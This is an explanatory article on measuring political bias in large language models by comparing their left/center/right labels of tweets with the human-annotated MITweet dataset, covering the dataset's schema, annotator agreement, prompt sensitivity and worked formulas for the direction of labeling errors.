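# Measuring political bias in large language models with human-annotated tweets

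## What political bias means when a model labels a tweet

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Such a model is politically biased if its output consistently leans left or right. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) do not count a model as biased if it argues for both sides, because political scientists understand an ideology as a stable and connected set of ideas.

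Researchers have mostly looked for political bias by asking models for their opinions. Another approach is to have a model label people's tweets as left, center or right, then compare its labels with those of human readers. If the model keeps placing tweets further to one side than the human readers do, that is evidence of bias. MITweet, a collection of 12,594 English tweets that people labelled on twelve political dimensions, makes this comparison possible.

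### How a tweet gets its label

To use a model as a classifier, a researcher writes a prompt that combines fixed instructions with the tweet to be labeled. The instructions set out the task, list the permitted labels, define each one and perhaps give a few worked examples. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) describes the procedure as constrained text completion. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the most likely continuation supplies the label, which may be wrong. Researchers often set the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero so that a second run gives nearly the same answers.

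Annotators are people who label texts according to instructions. Their instructions, like a good prompt, are based on a schema, which is the set of written definitions of Left and Right on each subject. Several annotators usually label the same text independently, and sometimes they disagree. The researcher can then take a majority vote, which gives the text the label most annotators chose, have the annotators discuss it, or ask one more person to decide. The result is the reference label, which the researcher compares with the model's answer. Papers often call it the ground truth or the gold label, but even carefully made reference labels can contain errors, as Fang and colleagues point out.

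### Ideology, stance, party and reader

A label such as "left" can refer to several different things, and studies do not always keep them apart.

*Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (Daffara, Padó and Ceron, 2026), a review of 227 papers, distinguishes ideology, a stable system of ideas that a group shares and applies across topics, from stance, a position on a particular target such as a politician, policy, event or claim. *Stance Detection* (Burnham, 2023) defines stance as how a person would answer a proposition, which makes it different from sentiment. Burnham's example, "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", is cheerful in tone but hostile to Trump. A single tweet seldom contains a whole ideology, so whoever labels it "left" has usually worked out its stance on something and then applied a rule about which side that stance belongs to.

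An author's party is distinct from the ideology of a tweet. Joseph, Williams and Lazer (2026), in *A conceptual framework for ideology in online discourse*, class "Republican" as a social identity, separate from the values, attitudes and beliefs that make up an ideology. Daffara and colleagues note that much work in language processing nevertheless uses party as a label for ideology, which is convenient because a politician's party is on the public record. But a text can reveal very little about its author's party. Törnberg (2024), in *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, asked people and models to guess the party of American politicians from single messages. One message, written by a Republican, praised Down Syndrome Awareness Month and the part that people with the condition play in their communities. Two of three experts and eight of ten crowd workers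 guessed that a Democrat wrote it. An annotator labeling the ideology of the words alone could reasonably have chosen center.

A label also depends on the reader's knowledge and politics. Burnham found two tweets in a widely used dataset that both supported the Spanish-language broadcaster Univision. Annotators labelling attitudes to Donald Trump marked one "against" and the other "neutral", apparently because only some of them knew that Trump had quarrelled with the network. A reader's political sympathies could shift a label in the same way. When the reader is a language model, the researcher hopes to infer those sympathies, or whatever in the model corresponds to them, from its labels.

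### Three ways to measure a model's lean

Researchers most often measure political bias in language models with a questionnaire. The Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, scores agreement or disagreement with 62 propositions as a position on an economic axis and a social axis. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes a careful version that presents the answer options in both orders and averages the two results. The paper's baseline model scored firmly in the left-libertarian quadrant, where earlier studies had placed OpenAI's GPT models.

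Researchers can also examine text that a model writes. Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, collected 4,600 posts by politicians in 23 countries. They had models reply to or comment on the posts and answer multiple-choice questions about them. For the United States, most models favored posts by Democrats over posts by Republicans.

The remaining option, which includes labelling tweets, is to study the labels a model gives to texts or sources that other people produced. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2025) cites work in which GPT-4 classified the political bias of news sources with a slight left skew relative to humans.

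Questionnaires are cheap and easy to repeat, but their results depend heavily on how the researcher asks. Faulborn and colleagues took 89 political statements from the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey. They wrote three versions of each statement, one of them expressing the opposite political view, and put ten different openings in front of each version. Eleven models answered all thirty combinations of each statement three times, which gave 88,110 responses. Another model, specially trained for the task, then sorted the free-text answers into agreement, disagreement and neutrality.

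The wording of the prompt changed the measured political leaning of the base version of Llama 2 7B, which had no further training to follow instructions. The model scored moderately left when the prompt began "Give your opinion on the provided statement" and strongly right when it began "Please respond to the provided statement". The choice of questionnaire mattered too. GPT-3.5 agreed with a Political Compass item saying that people who refuse work should not expect society's support, and with a World Values Survey item saying that government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone. Overall, the Political Compass Test made GPT-3.5 look more biased than the World Values Survey did.

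Questionnaires still measure something. Models with instruction training, the kind most people use, leaned left whichever opening Faulborn and colleagues chose, and the opening mainly changed how far left they leaned. Later work confirms that results are sensitive to the prompt, though. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested changes of language, instruction wording, option order and persona, and all seven models with more than a billion parameters shifted by statistically significant amounts on both axes.

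Several groups have therefore looked for evidence closer to real politics. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, object that the usual questionnaires contain only 20 to 65 items. They had models vote on thousands of real motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments and compared the votes with those of the parties. The models again came out left of center or near it. But a model's answers can still be inconsistent when the material is realistic. Osman and colleagues tested one Google model, Gemma 3 12B, on 2,000 cases and discarded those in which its multiple-choice answers disagreed too much. In the remaining 1,460, its multiple-choice answers, replies and comments expressed the same stance only 48.9% of the time.

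### What the labelling method assumes

Labelling has one clear advantage over asking a model for its opinions, which is that its label for a tweet can be checked against the reference label in an annotated dataset. A question such as whether government should provide for everyone has no reference answer. Labels can also be fairly stable. When Törnberg varied the instructions, GPT-4's party guesses agreed with one another at 0.982, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. That format was easy, with only two parties to choose from, and the result may not carry over to a schema with many dimensions.

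The method assumes that the reference is right. Törnberg's study gives an idea of what happens when it is wrong, because he knew each author's real party without relying on annotators. An early version of GPT-4 was right on 93.4% of 500 American messages, and the majority vote of three experts was right on 86%. The model was therefore right and the vote wrong on at least 37 messages (our calculation). If the expert vote had been the reference, all of these would have counted as errors by the model.

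It also assumes that errors in one direction show a political lean. This assumption is harder to defend, because a model may have learned a different definition of "left" from the schema's, and a reader with strong left-wing views might just as well see centrist tweets as right-wing.

The word "bias" is disputed. Hagendorff argues that a left lean is the predictable result of training models to be harmless and honest, and that calling it a bias presupposes a neutral position that is neither feasible nor desirable. The labelling method avoids part of this dispute by defining bias as departure from the annotators' labels, so a mislabelled tweet is a mistake whatever one thinks of the politics. But the choice of who annotates the tweets and who writes the schema still raises the question of neutrality.

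### Why the errors matter

Social scientists already use models to code political text on a large scale. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reviewed 93 papers on the practice, 85 of which recommended it, at least under some conditions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published studies with 18 models and used the results to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even with the best models they tested, the labels led to a wrong statistical conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses. For ideology and issue framing, the figure passed 65% in some configurations.

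*Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) examines a set of tweets about abortion, 67.5% of which the reference labels marked as against it. Two open models, Mistral and Qwen, labeled 43.9% as against, and a third, Zephyr, labeled 27.9%. Anyone who relied on Zephyr would have reported opposition as a minority view. The models had shifted toward the label "none", which the paper treats as a bias toward neutrality, though the shortfall might look like a left lean because opposition to abortion is a conservative position.

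Platforms are moving the same way. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, said in June 2026 that AI did half of its content review. The company planned for AI to do more than 90% of the review for some formats by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report that The News International summarized in *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). Dupré (2026) recounts in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that by November employees were complaining that the systems missed nuance and removed posts they should have left up. Meta replied that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans and that claims of politically motivated enforcement are baseless. None of this is evidence of a partisan lean, since a moderation system looks for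 violations of rules and does not sort posts into left and right. But a lower error rate would not rule out a lean, because the remaining mistakes could still fall mostly on one side.

### Accuracy, macro-F1 and Krippendorff's alpha

Accuracy is the share of texts on which the model's label matches the reference label. Suppose the reference labels for ten tweets are eight Left and two Right. A model that labels all ten Left has an accuracy of 80%, although it mislabels both right-wing tweets.

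Macro-F1 exposes this kind of failure. For each label, precision is the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of texts with that reference label that the model labeled correctly. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two (2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)). In the example, Left has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.89. Right has an F1 of 0 because the model identified none of the Right texts. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the labels' F1 scores, here 0.44, so the rare label counts as much as the common one. Papers on MITweet use the prefix differently. *Encoding Hierarchical Schema via Concept Flow for Multifaceted Ideology Detection* (2024), for instance, uses "macro" to mean an average over the twelve political dimensions.

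Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among annotators, or between a model and a reference, and corrects for chance. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the same labels were paired at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. For ordered labels, a common version squares the distance between them. If Left, Center and Right are coded as −1, 0 and +1, confusing Left with Right counts four times as much as confusing Left with Center.

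In an education study by Fang and colleagues, a model and human experts scored how specific ten students' goals were, from 0 to 2. The model's score matched the experts' in three cases and was one point too high in the other seven. The average squared difference is 0.7, against 0.9 for random pairing (our calculation), and 1 − 0.7/0.9 gives the published alpha of 0.222. A loose definition of "specific" in the prompt probably caused the high scores, and alpha rose to 0.894 after several rewrites.

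All seven errors were in the same direction, but alpha does not measure direction. If the model's scores were swapped with the experts', the model would be too low seven times instead of too high, but alpha would still be 0.222, and accuracy and macro-F1 would not change either. To detect a lean, a researcher has to keep the sign of each error.

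## Check what the labels mean: how MITweet was made

Whether an error goes left or right depends on how the reference labels define Left and Right. MITweet defines them separately for each of twelve political dimensions, called facets, and some of the definitions would surprise an American reader. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2023) built the dataset, described in *Ideology Takes Multiple Looks*, because they objected to giving a text a single political label. People can lean left on one subject and right on another, and a short tweet can touch on several subjects.

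### Collecting the tweets

Liu and colleagues chose 14 topics that people had argued about in recent years. Most concern American politics: abortion, women's rights, mass shootings, George Floyd, Black Lives Matter, the Capitol riot, the Mexican border, the political parties, democracy, and two acts of Congress on inflation and semiconductors. The others are Covid-19, the energy crisis and the war in Ukraine. For each topic, they searched Twitter for a few keywords over a period of intense discussion. The abortion search, for instance, used #RoeVWade and ran from June to August 2022, the summer the US Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade. The searches found 41,499 tweets in total.

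The researchers then removed duplicates and retweets, deleted user names and links, and dropped tweets with fewer than 15 or more than 130 words. Without the user names, an annotator cannot always tell who a reply is addressed to, which can make sarcasm harder to spot.

They also filtered the tweets by popularity, on the grounds that popular tweets more often express a clear or controversial view. Each tweet received a "heat score":

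- spread = 0.3 × likes + 0.6 × comments + 0.1 × retweets
- user = 0.3 × tweets posted + 0.6 × followers + 0.1 × accounts followed
- heat = 0.6 × spread + 0.4 × user

The researchers set a threshold by hand for each topic and removed tweets that scored below it. The formula adds raw counts, and follower counts are usually far larger than like counts. By our calculation, 100,000 followers add 24,000 points to a tweet's score, while 1,000 likes add only 180. Liu and colleagues do not mention rescaling the counts. If they used the formula as written, the filter mostly favored large accounts, and MITweet is less useful for studying how ordinary users write about politics.

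Cleaning left 28,967 tweets, from which the researchers drew about 17,000 at random for annotation. They cannot have sampled every topic at the same rate, because they drew 59% of the cleaned tweets overall, but the finished dataset contains 80% of those on abortion and only 12% of those on Covid-19 (our calculation). Women's rights, the war in Ukraine and abortion make up 55% of MITweet, so any average over the whole dataset largely reflects these three topics, in proportions that the researchers set.

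### What Left and Right mean on each facet

The schema groups the twelve facets into five domains. The table paraphrases the definitions that Liu and colleagues give.

| Domain | Facet | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | Political Regime | Socialism: public ownership of property | Capitalism: private ownership of the means of production |
| Politics | State Structure | Centralism: power belongs with the central authority | Federalism: the center shares power with the constituent parts |
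| Economy | Economic Orientation | Command economy: government makes most of the important economic decisions | Market economy: individuals, organizations and companies guide decisions |
| Economy | Economic Equality | Outcome equality: all groups receive the same treatment or distribution | Opportunity equality: all groups have equal access to resources |
| Culture | Ethical Pursuit | Ethical liberalism: support for sexual liberation, same-sex marriage and abortion | Ethical conservatism: moral norms and religious doctrine should restrict behavior |
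| Culture | Church-State Relations | Secularism: separation of religious and state power | Caesaropapism: union of religious and state power |
| Culture | Cultural Value | Collectivism: the individual is subordinate to the group | Individualism: the individual matters most |
| Diplomacy | Diplomatic Strategy | Globalism: foreign policy needs an international perspective | Isolationism: a country should avoid entanglements with others |
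| Diplomacy | Military Force | Militarism: strong armed forces are necessary to gain political or economic advantages | Pacifism: all violence between countries is wrong |
| Society | Social Development | Revolutionism: social goals require direct and noticeable action | Reformism: society should change gradually |
| Society | Justice Orientation | Result justice: people should receive fair shares and fair treatment | Procedural justice: the authorities should make fair decisions |
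| Society | Personal Right | Social responsibility: more emphasis on individuals' responsibilities | Individual right: more emphasis on protecting individual rights |

Some of these pairs are not opposites. On Justice Orientation, a person who protests against a police killing may want both fair treatment for Black people and fair decisions by the authorities. The annotators still chose Left for 352 of the 374 George Floyd tweets that have a label on this facet. The written definitions alone are unlikely to produce such a lopsided result, so the annotators probably also relied on examples from their training.

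The original schema doesn't define Center for any facet. Liu and colleagues explain only that a Center tweet expresses a centrist ideology, while a tweet with no ideology is "Unrelated" to the facet. A later paper from the same group, *Encoding Hierarchical Schema via Concept Flow for Multifaceted Ideology Detection*, added definitions. For Military Force, it defines Center as the view that a country needs armed defense but should prioritize resolving conflicts without violence. A researcher who puts these definitions into a prompt may be giving the model a rule that the annotators didn't have.

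### How three annotators produced one label

The project had 56 annotators, including graduate students from schools of public management, social science and communications. Liu and colleagues work at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan, China. They do not report where the annotators came from, how well they knew American politics or what their political views were.

Three randomly chosen annotators labeled each tweet. For each facet, an annotator first decided whether the tweet was Related, meaning that it expressed its author's ideology on the subject, or Unrelated. For example, a plain news report about fighting near Kyiv would be Unrelated to Military Force. If the facet was Related, the annotator then chose Left, Center or Right.

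The researchers combined the three answers by majority vote, with some extra rules for disagreements:

| Annotators choosing Related | Their choices of Left, Center or Right | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | Not needed | Marked the facet Unrelated |
| Two | Both the same | Kept that label |
| Two | Different | Discarded the tweet |
| Three | At least two the same | Kept the majority label |
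| Three | All different | Discarded the tweet |

About 74.1% of the tweets passed, which left 12,594 and removed roughly 4,400. The rules are stricter about some disagreements than others. If two annotators choose Left for a facet and the third chooses Right, the tweet stays in the dataset with that facet labeled Left. If one chooses Left, another Center and the third Unrelated, the whole tweet is removed, even when all three agree on every other facet. A tweet that touches on many facets also has more chances to fail. The remaining tweets are easier to agree on than the original sample, which matters for any estimate of how much annotator disagreement affects measured bias.

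### A tweet about abortion

Liu and colleagues illustrate the schema with a tweet about the end of Roe v. Wade. Its author believes in bodily autonomy and the sanctity of life, thinks abortion is sometimes necessary, and writes that "being pro-life requires being pro-choice". The tweet ends by calling the court's decision a setback for human rights. It has labels on three facets and is Unrelated to the other nine.

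The label for Ethical Pursuit is Left because the definition of ethical liberalism explicitly includes support for abortion. An annotator who gave more weight to the sanctity of life could have chosen Center.

The label on Social Development is also Left, which stands for the view that social goals require direct and noticeable action. This label is harder to derive from the text because the author criticizes a decision but proposes no action. Liu and colleagues refer to the tweet's "radical attitude", so tone may have influenced the label. Someone applying the definition strictly could have chosen Unrelated.

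The label for the Personal Right facet is Right because the tweet's author defends bodily autonomy and human rights, and the schema puts individual rights on the right. Liu and colleagues see this as the advantage of having several facets, because a single "left" label would hide the author's support for individual rights, which they describe as conservative or right-leaning in sociology.

Most Americans would probably regard the whole tweet as left of center. A language model that labelled it Left on Personal Right would be following ordinary American usage, but its label would count as a leftward error when compared with MITweet's.

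### Where the schema departs from American usage

Military Force is the clearest departure, because MITweet labels militarism Left and pacifism Right. In the United States, Republicans are more likely than Democrats to favor military strength. According to Pew Research Center's *Views of foreign policy*, 90% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic think good diplomacy is the best way to ensure peace. Republicans are divided, with 53% choosing diplomacy and 46% choosing military strength. The Institute for Global Affairs' *Reckless Peacemaker?* (2025) puts 40% of Republicans in a group that sees a strong military as the best way to secure peace, while most Democrats favor diplomacy and international cooperation.

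Political scientists often use the same left-right order as the American public. The Manifesto Project collects party platforms from many countries, codes each statement in them, and has a widely used scale for placing parties. Favorable statements about the military count toward the right on this scale, and statements against the military or in favor of peace count toward the left, as described in *Multilingual estimation of political-party positioning* (Nikolaev, Ceron and Padó, 2023). Liu and colleagues chose the opposite order without explaining why.

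The definitions also have no obvious place for armed self-defense. Militarism means using force to gain an advantage, and pacifism condemns all violence between countries. Yet 94% of the labels on this facet come from tweets about the war in Ukraine (our calculation), and many people who wrote about that war supported a country that was defending itself. Another of the paper's examples shows the difficulty. Someone tweeting about the Russian invasion asks why "we" did little more than take notes for history when so much was known beforehand. The tweet's label on Military Force is Right, which means pacifist, but a reader could just as easily take it as a complaint that other countries failed to act, perhaps by military means.

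The reversal can also confuse researchers. In *Ideology as a Problem*, Xia, Tang and Li (2026) changed a model's label for "Military action is necessary to defend national interests" from Left to Right and presented the change as a correction, although Left fits MITweet's definition better.

Personal Right has more academic support. The Manifesto Project's scale also counts favorable mentions of freedom and human rights toward the right, although Nikolaev and colleagues note that critics have repeatedly attacked the scale. But Americans on the left often express their demands as individual rights, especially on the topics that dominate MITweet. On this facet, 92% of labeled women's rights tweets are Right, as are 86% of labeled abortion tweets, even though 70% of the Ethical Pursuit labels on abortion tweets are Left. These two topics account for 2,451 of the Right labels on Personal Right,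 or 41% of all the Right labels in the dataset (our calculations).

Other facets are closer to everyday usage. For example, support for same-sex marriage is labeled Left, and support for free markets is labeled Right. Swapping Left and Right throughout therefore would not fix the schema, and researchers have to check each facet separately.

### How many labels there are, and how far annotators agreed

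Of the 12,594 tweets, 11,649 are Related to at least one facet. These have 17,105 Left, Center or Right labels in total, about 1.5 per tweet. The table gives the counts and annotator agreement, with Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100 as in the paper.

| Facet | Left | Center | Right | Total | Alpha |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Political Regime | 39 | 14 | 59 | 112 | 92.8 |
| State Structure | 67 | 88 | 136 | 291 | 88.1 |
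| Economic Orientation | 294 | 297 | 168 | 759 | 86.1 |
| Economic Equality | 520 | 119 | 33 | 672 | 77.5 |
| Ethical Pursuit | 1,976 | 465 | 494 | 2,935 | 80.3 |
| Church-State Relations | 33 | 17 | 18 | 68 | 89.3 |
| Cultural Value | 95 | 11 | 48 | 154 | 93.0 |
| Diplomatic Strategy | 711 | 421 | 440 | 1,572 | 90.2 |
| Military Force | 132 | 575 | 1,130 | 1,837 | 71.6 |
| Social Development | 1,236 | 287 | 214 | 1,737 | 84.0 |
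| Justice Orientation | 3,058 | 281 | 113 | 3,452 | 68.6 |
| Personal Right | 171 | 241 | 3,104 | 3,516 | 75.7 |

Across all facets, 49% of the labels are Left, 16% are Center and 35% are Right. However, 71% of the Right labels come from Military Force and Personal Right, the two facets where Right is least likely to match what an American means by it. Without those two facets, the labels are much less balanced, with 68% Left and only 15% Right (our calculations).

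Alpha averages 83.1 over the twelve facets, which Liu and colleagues consider satisfactory. That average weights every facet equally, so the four rarest facets count for a third of it, although they contain less than 4% of the labels. All four have an alpha above 88. Weighting each facet by its number of labels lowers the average to 77.9 (our calculation), because Justice Orientation, Military Force and Personal Right have the lowest alphas and hold about half of all the labels.

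Alpha can be low even when annotators rarely disagree. When nearly all the labels are the same, chance alone would produce a lot of agreement, so a few disagreements are enough to lower alpha. On Justice Orientation, 89% of the labels are Left, and two labels drawn at random would differ only about 21% of the time. Its alpha of 0.686 therefore implies that pairs of annotators differed about 6.5% of the time. On Diplomatic Strategy, the labels are more evenly spread and alpha is 0.902, yet the implied disagreement is almost the same, at 6.3%. Military Force has the highest implied disagreement of the twelve facets, at 14.7%.

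These are our own rough estimates. They assume that the annotators used the three labels in the same proportions as the final dataset, and that alpha treats every disagreement as equally serious. Liu and colleagues do not say which version of alpha they used, or whether they calculated it before or after discarding the tweets that failed the agreement check. If they calculated alpha afterwards, the published figures overstate how well the annotators agreed on the original sample.

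### The case for the labels' quality

Liu and colleagues' main argument for MITweet is that people read and labelled every tweet. Many earlier datasets used distant supervision, in which each text takes its label from its source. For example, every article from a conservative newspaper is labelled conservative. This is cheap and allows datasets with millions of texts, but it mislabels any text that does not fit its source, such as the Republican's message about Down Syndrome Awareness Month in Törnberg's study.

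The paper compares MITweet with eight earlier datasets. Five of them had no manual annotation, and none had labels on several dimensions. The comparison leaves out Sinno, Oviedo and colleagues (2021), whose trained annotators labelled 721 paragraphs of news on three dimensions (social, economic and foreign policy). MITweet was therefore not the first manually annotated dataset with several dimensions, though it is much larger and covers more of them.

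The researchers also trained the annotators thoroughly. They explained the schema with examples and then ran several trial rounds. After each round they collected questions, discussed the most frequent inconsistencies and retrained the annotators. The real annotation began only when at least 70% of tweets passed the agreement check and average alpha reached 0.75. The annotators then worked on one topic at a time, starting each with an introduction to its background and some representative tweets.

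This kind of training makes annotators more consistent, but it can also teach them a shared convention. If the trainers present a demand for abortion rights as an example of Right on Personal Right, the annotators will agree on that label even if they would have chosen a different one on their own. High agreement is therefore good evidence that they applied the schema in the same way, but much weaker evidence that other readers would recognize the labeled tweets as left or right.

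The same problem affects another check in the paper. Liu and colleagues reasoned that Black Lives Matter, as a movement for racial equality and social reform, should be Left on Justice Orientation, Social Development and Ethical Pursuit, and Right on Personal Right. For each facet, between 81% and 89% of the labels were on the expected side. But the annotators may not have reached their answers independently of the researchers' expectations, because the same researchers had given them an introduction to the topic and representative examples. The paper does not describe what these contained, so the match could reflect the tweets, the training or both.

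### What the researchers released

Liu and colleagues published the dataset and their code on GitHub. For each tweet, the data contain one final relevance label per facet and, where the facet is Related, one final label of Left, Center or Right. They do not include the three annotators' separate answers or any record of the annotators' politics. The researchers also removed all information about who wrote the tweets.

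Users of the data therefore cannot tell whether a Left label was unanimous or decided by two votes to one, recalculate alpha, or test whether left-wing and right-wing annotators labelled the same tweets differently. They also cannot adjust a model to one annotator. Xia and colleagues call their method "annotator-specific", but the MITweet labels they used combine the judgments of a group.

### How well trained classifiers reproduced the labels

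Liu and colleagues also tested whether three language models could learn to label tweets as the annotators had. The models, BERT, RoBERTa and BERTweet, are much smaller than those behind today's chatbots. BERTweet had already been trained on 850 million English tweets. The researchers trained each model on 70% of MITweet, used 15% to tune it and tested it on the remaining 15%.

The models had the same two tasks as the annotators. BERTweet did best at judging relevance, with an F1 score of 70.3 when the researchers pooled its answers on all facets. For the second task, labeling tweets Left, Center or Right, the researchers gave the models each tweet with either the name of the facet or a list of 18 "indicators", words that appear unusually often in tweets related to that facet. For Justice Orientation these included "women", "rights" and #BlackLivesMatter. With indicators, BERTweet chose the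 correct label 76.4% of the time.

That is a modest result. A program that ignored the tweets and always gave each facet's most common label would be right 72.2% of the time on MITweet as a whole (our calculation). On Justice Orientation, BERTweet's accuracy was 88.9%, while always answering Left would give 88.6%. The weakness is clearer in BERTweet's macro-F1, which averaged only 42.7 over the twelve facets. A model can therefore get high accuracy on MITweet by learning which side is most common for each facet, without much understanding of individual tweets.

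The models did worse on topics that were missing from their training data. When Liu and colleagues held back the tweets on the Capitol riot and George Floyd, BERTweet's pooled F1 score for Left, Center and Right was 52.4 on those topics, compared with 69.3 in the ordinary test. Forty training examples from each new topic raised the score for relevance by about 10 points but helped only slightly with ideology. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model needs background knowledge about a topic. The annotators had received background knowledge on each topic before starting it, along with examples of how to apply the schema.

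Giving a classifier written definitions of the labels helps a little. The later *Encoding Hierarchical Schema via Concept Flow for Multifaceted Ideology Detection* combined BERTweet with the schema's definitions of the facets and labels, which raised the pooled F1 score from 69.3 to 70.9 and the average over facets from 42.7 to 47.3. ChatGPT and Llama 2, which were not trained on MITweet and had only a few examples in the prompt, matched the annotators' labels less often.

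## Collect the model's labels and compute the direction of its errors

A researcher can find the direction of a model's errors by collecting a label from the model for every reference label and subtracting one from the other. The subtraction is simple, but small details of the prompt can change the model's labels, so most of the work comes before it.

### Fix the definitions shown to the model

The prompt should contain the definitions that the annotators used, or the model and the annotators will be doing different tasks. Even then, the model may not apply them. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this by swapping definitions among the labels of three political datasets. On news reports about American protests, the open model Mistral 7B followed the new definition 10.8% of the time and the label's original meaning 55.8% of the time.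 Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, also favored the original meanings, by 57% to 24.5%, in a smaller test on 200 reports.

MITweet defines Left as militarism on one facet. A model could have that definition in its prompt and still use "Left" in the everyday American sense.

Labeled examples had more influence than definitions. When Mishra and colleagues gave every definition a new label but left the old labels on the examples, Mistral's F1 score against the new meanings was about 0.02. Relabeling the examples to match raised the score to between 0.49 and 0.70. Any examples in the prompt should therefore follow the same schema as the reference labels. The strongest commercial models may follow definitions more closely than these open models, but the label swap is easy to try on whichever model is under study.

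The researcher also has to choose a prompt without fitting it to the test data. Fang and colleagues recommend trying several prompts, selecting one, and then evaluating it on texts that were not used to choose it.

### Decide how to treat refusals and "Unrelated"

In the simplest design, the model receives only the tweets that MITweet's annotators marked Related to a facet and labels each one Left, Center or Right on that facet, so every reference label has a model label to compare it with.

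The alternative is to let the model also answer "Unrelated", which is closer to how people would use it on new tweets. But each tweet it labels "Unrelated" then drops out of the comparison. If this happens to Right tweets more often than Left ones, the remaining tweets no longer represent the original sample. Counting "Unrelated" as 0 would not help, because it would treat a missed tweet as a centrist one. It is better to report the share of "Unrelated" answers separately for Left, Center and Right tweets. These shares can also depend on the prompt, as did the share of abortion tweets that models labeled "none" in *Two Wrongs, No Right*.

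A separate program can do the screening instead. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025) describes a filter that removed news articles as non-political only when it scored them above 0.99, so doubtful cases stayed in.

Models sometimes respond with something other than a label. In *Investigating Bias in LLM-Based Bias Detection*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2024) let models answer "uncertain" when labeling news articles, but Llama 2 and Mistral still refused or wrote something irrelevant about 20% of the time. A researcher should count these cases for each class rather than delete them without reporting it.

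### Vary the wording and the label order, and repeat the runs

Two prompts that mean the same thing can produce quite different labels. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, wrote 20 equivalent prompts for sorting 500 questions by the kind of answer they call for. With the temperature at zero, GPT-4o mini was right 80.8% of the time with the best wording and 54.6% with the worst. Wording made much less difference when the model rated how true claims were. A majority vote over ten prompts cut the variation on the question-sorting task by about 90%.

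A vote across prompt wordings removes errors specific to one wording, but not a lean that all the wordings share. It can also hide how much the lean varies between wordings. The researcher should therefore compute the direction of error for each wording as well as for the vote.

The order of the labels matters too. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models rate 200 sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale. They then reversed the scale, so that 1 meant "very positive" instead of "very negative". Between 8.5% and 19.5% of the ratings changed, depending on the model. For tweets, the equivalent check is to list Left first in one run and Right first in another. Changing the order produces a lean only if more labels move one way than the other, so the direction of error should be computed for both orders.

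Some of this variation is random. At a temperature of 0.7, two runs of the same prompt disagreed on up to 16% of the sentences. For four of the ten models, Wang and colleagues could not clearly distinguish the effect of label order from this noise. Without repeated runs, they might have attributed all of the variation to label order.

Moving the labeled examples to different places in the prompt changed 61.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings. Of the other changes tested one at a time, only reducing the number of labels consistently improved both accuracy and stability. This favors using Left, Center and Right over a finer scale, although a finer scale can reveal smaller shifts.

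Finally, the researcher should save the raw answers, the settings, the date and the exact version of the model. A company can change or withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers. A downloaded copy of an open model stays the same, which is one reason to prefer the open, local models that Fang and colleagues focus on.

### Net lean, reversals and error rates

Left labels count as −1, Center labels as 0 and Right labels as +1. An error is leftward if the model's label is to the left of the reference label, and rightward if it is to the right. In the formulas below, a "Left tweet" is one whose reference label is Left.

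- net lean = mean of the model's labels − mean of the reference labels
- Left-to-Right reversal rate = Left tweets that the model labels Right ÷ all Left tweets
- Right-to-Left reversal rate = Right tweets that the model labels Left ÷ all Right tweets
- per-class error rate = tweets of one class that receive a particular wrong label ÷ all tweets of that class

A negative net lean means the model places tweets further left, on average, than the reference does. Labeling a Left tweet as Right counts twice as much as labeling it as Center, because it moves the tweet two steps instead of one.

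Suppose a model gives these labels to every 100 tweets of each class:

| Reference label | Model says Left | Model says Center | Model says Right | Average error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Left | 80 | 15 | 5 | +0.25 |
| Center | 30 | 60 | 10 | −0.20 |
| Right | 20 | 25 | 55 | −0.65 |

The model is much better at recognizing Left tweets than Right ones, and it mislabels Center tweets as Left three times as often as it mislabels them as Right. In a sample with 100 tweets of each class, it makes 30 + 20 + 25 = 75 leftward errors and 15 + 5 + 10 = 30 rightward errors. It labels 130 tweets Left and 70 Right, so its mean label is (70 − 130) ÷ 300 = −0.20. The reference labels average 0, so the net lean is also −0.20.

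Now suppose that the sample contains 400 Left tweets, with 100 Center and 100 Right as before. The model behaves in exactly the same way:

| | 100 Left, 100 Center, 100 Right | 400 Left, 100 Center, 100 Right |
|---|---:|---:|
| Leftward errors | 75 | 75 |
| Rightward errors | 30 | 90 |
| Mean of the model's labels | −0.20 | −0.475 |
| Mean of the reference labels | 0 | −0.50 |
| Net lean | −0.20 | +0.025 |
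| Left-to-Right reversal rate | 5% | 5% |
| Right-to-Left reversal rate | 20% | 20% |

The net lean has changed sign, although the model has not changed. No label is further left than Left, so every mistake on a Left tweet is a rightward error, and a sample with more Left tweets gives the model more chances to err to the right. If there are equal numbers of Center and Right tweets, this model's net lean turns positive once Left tweets exceed about 63% of the sample.

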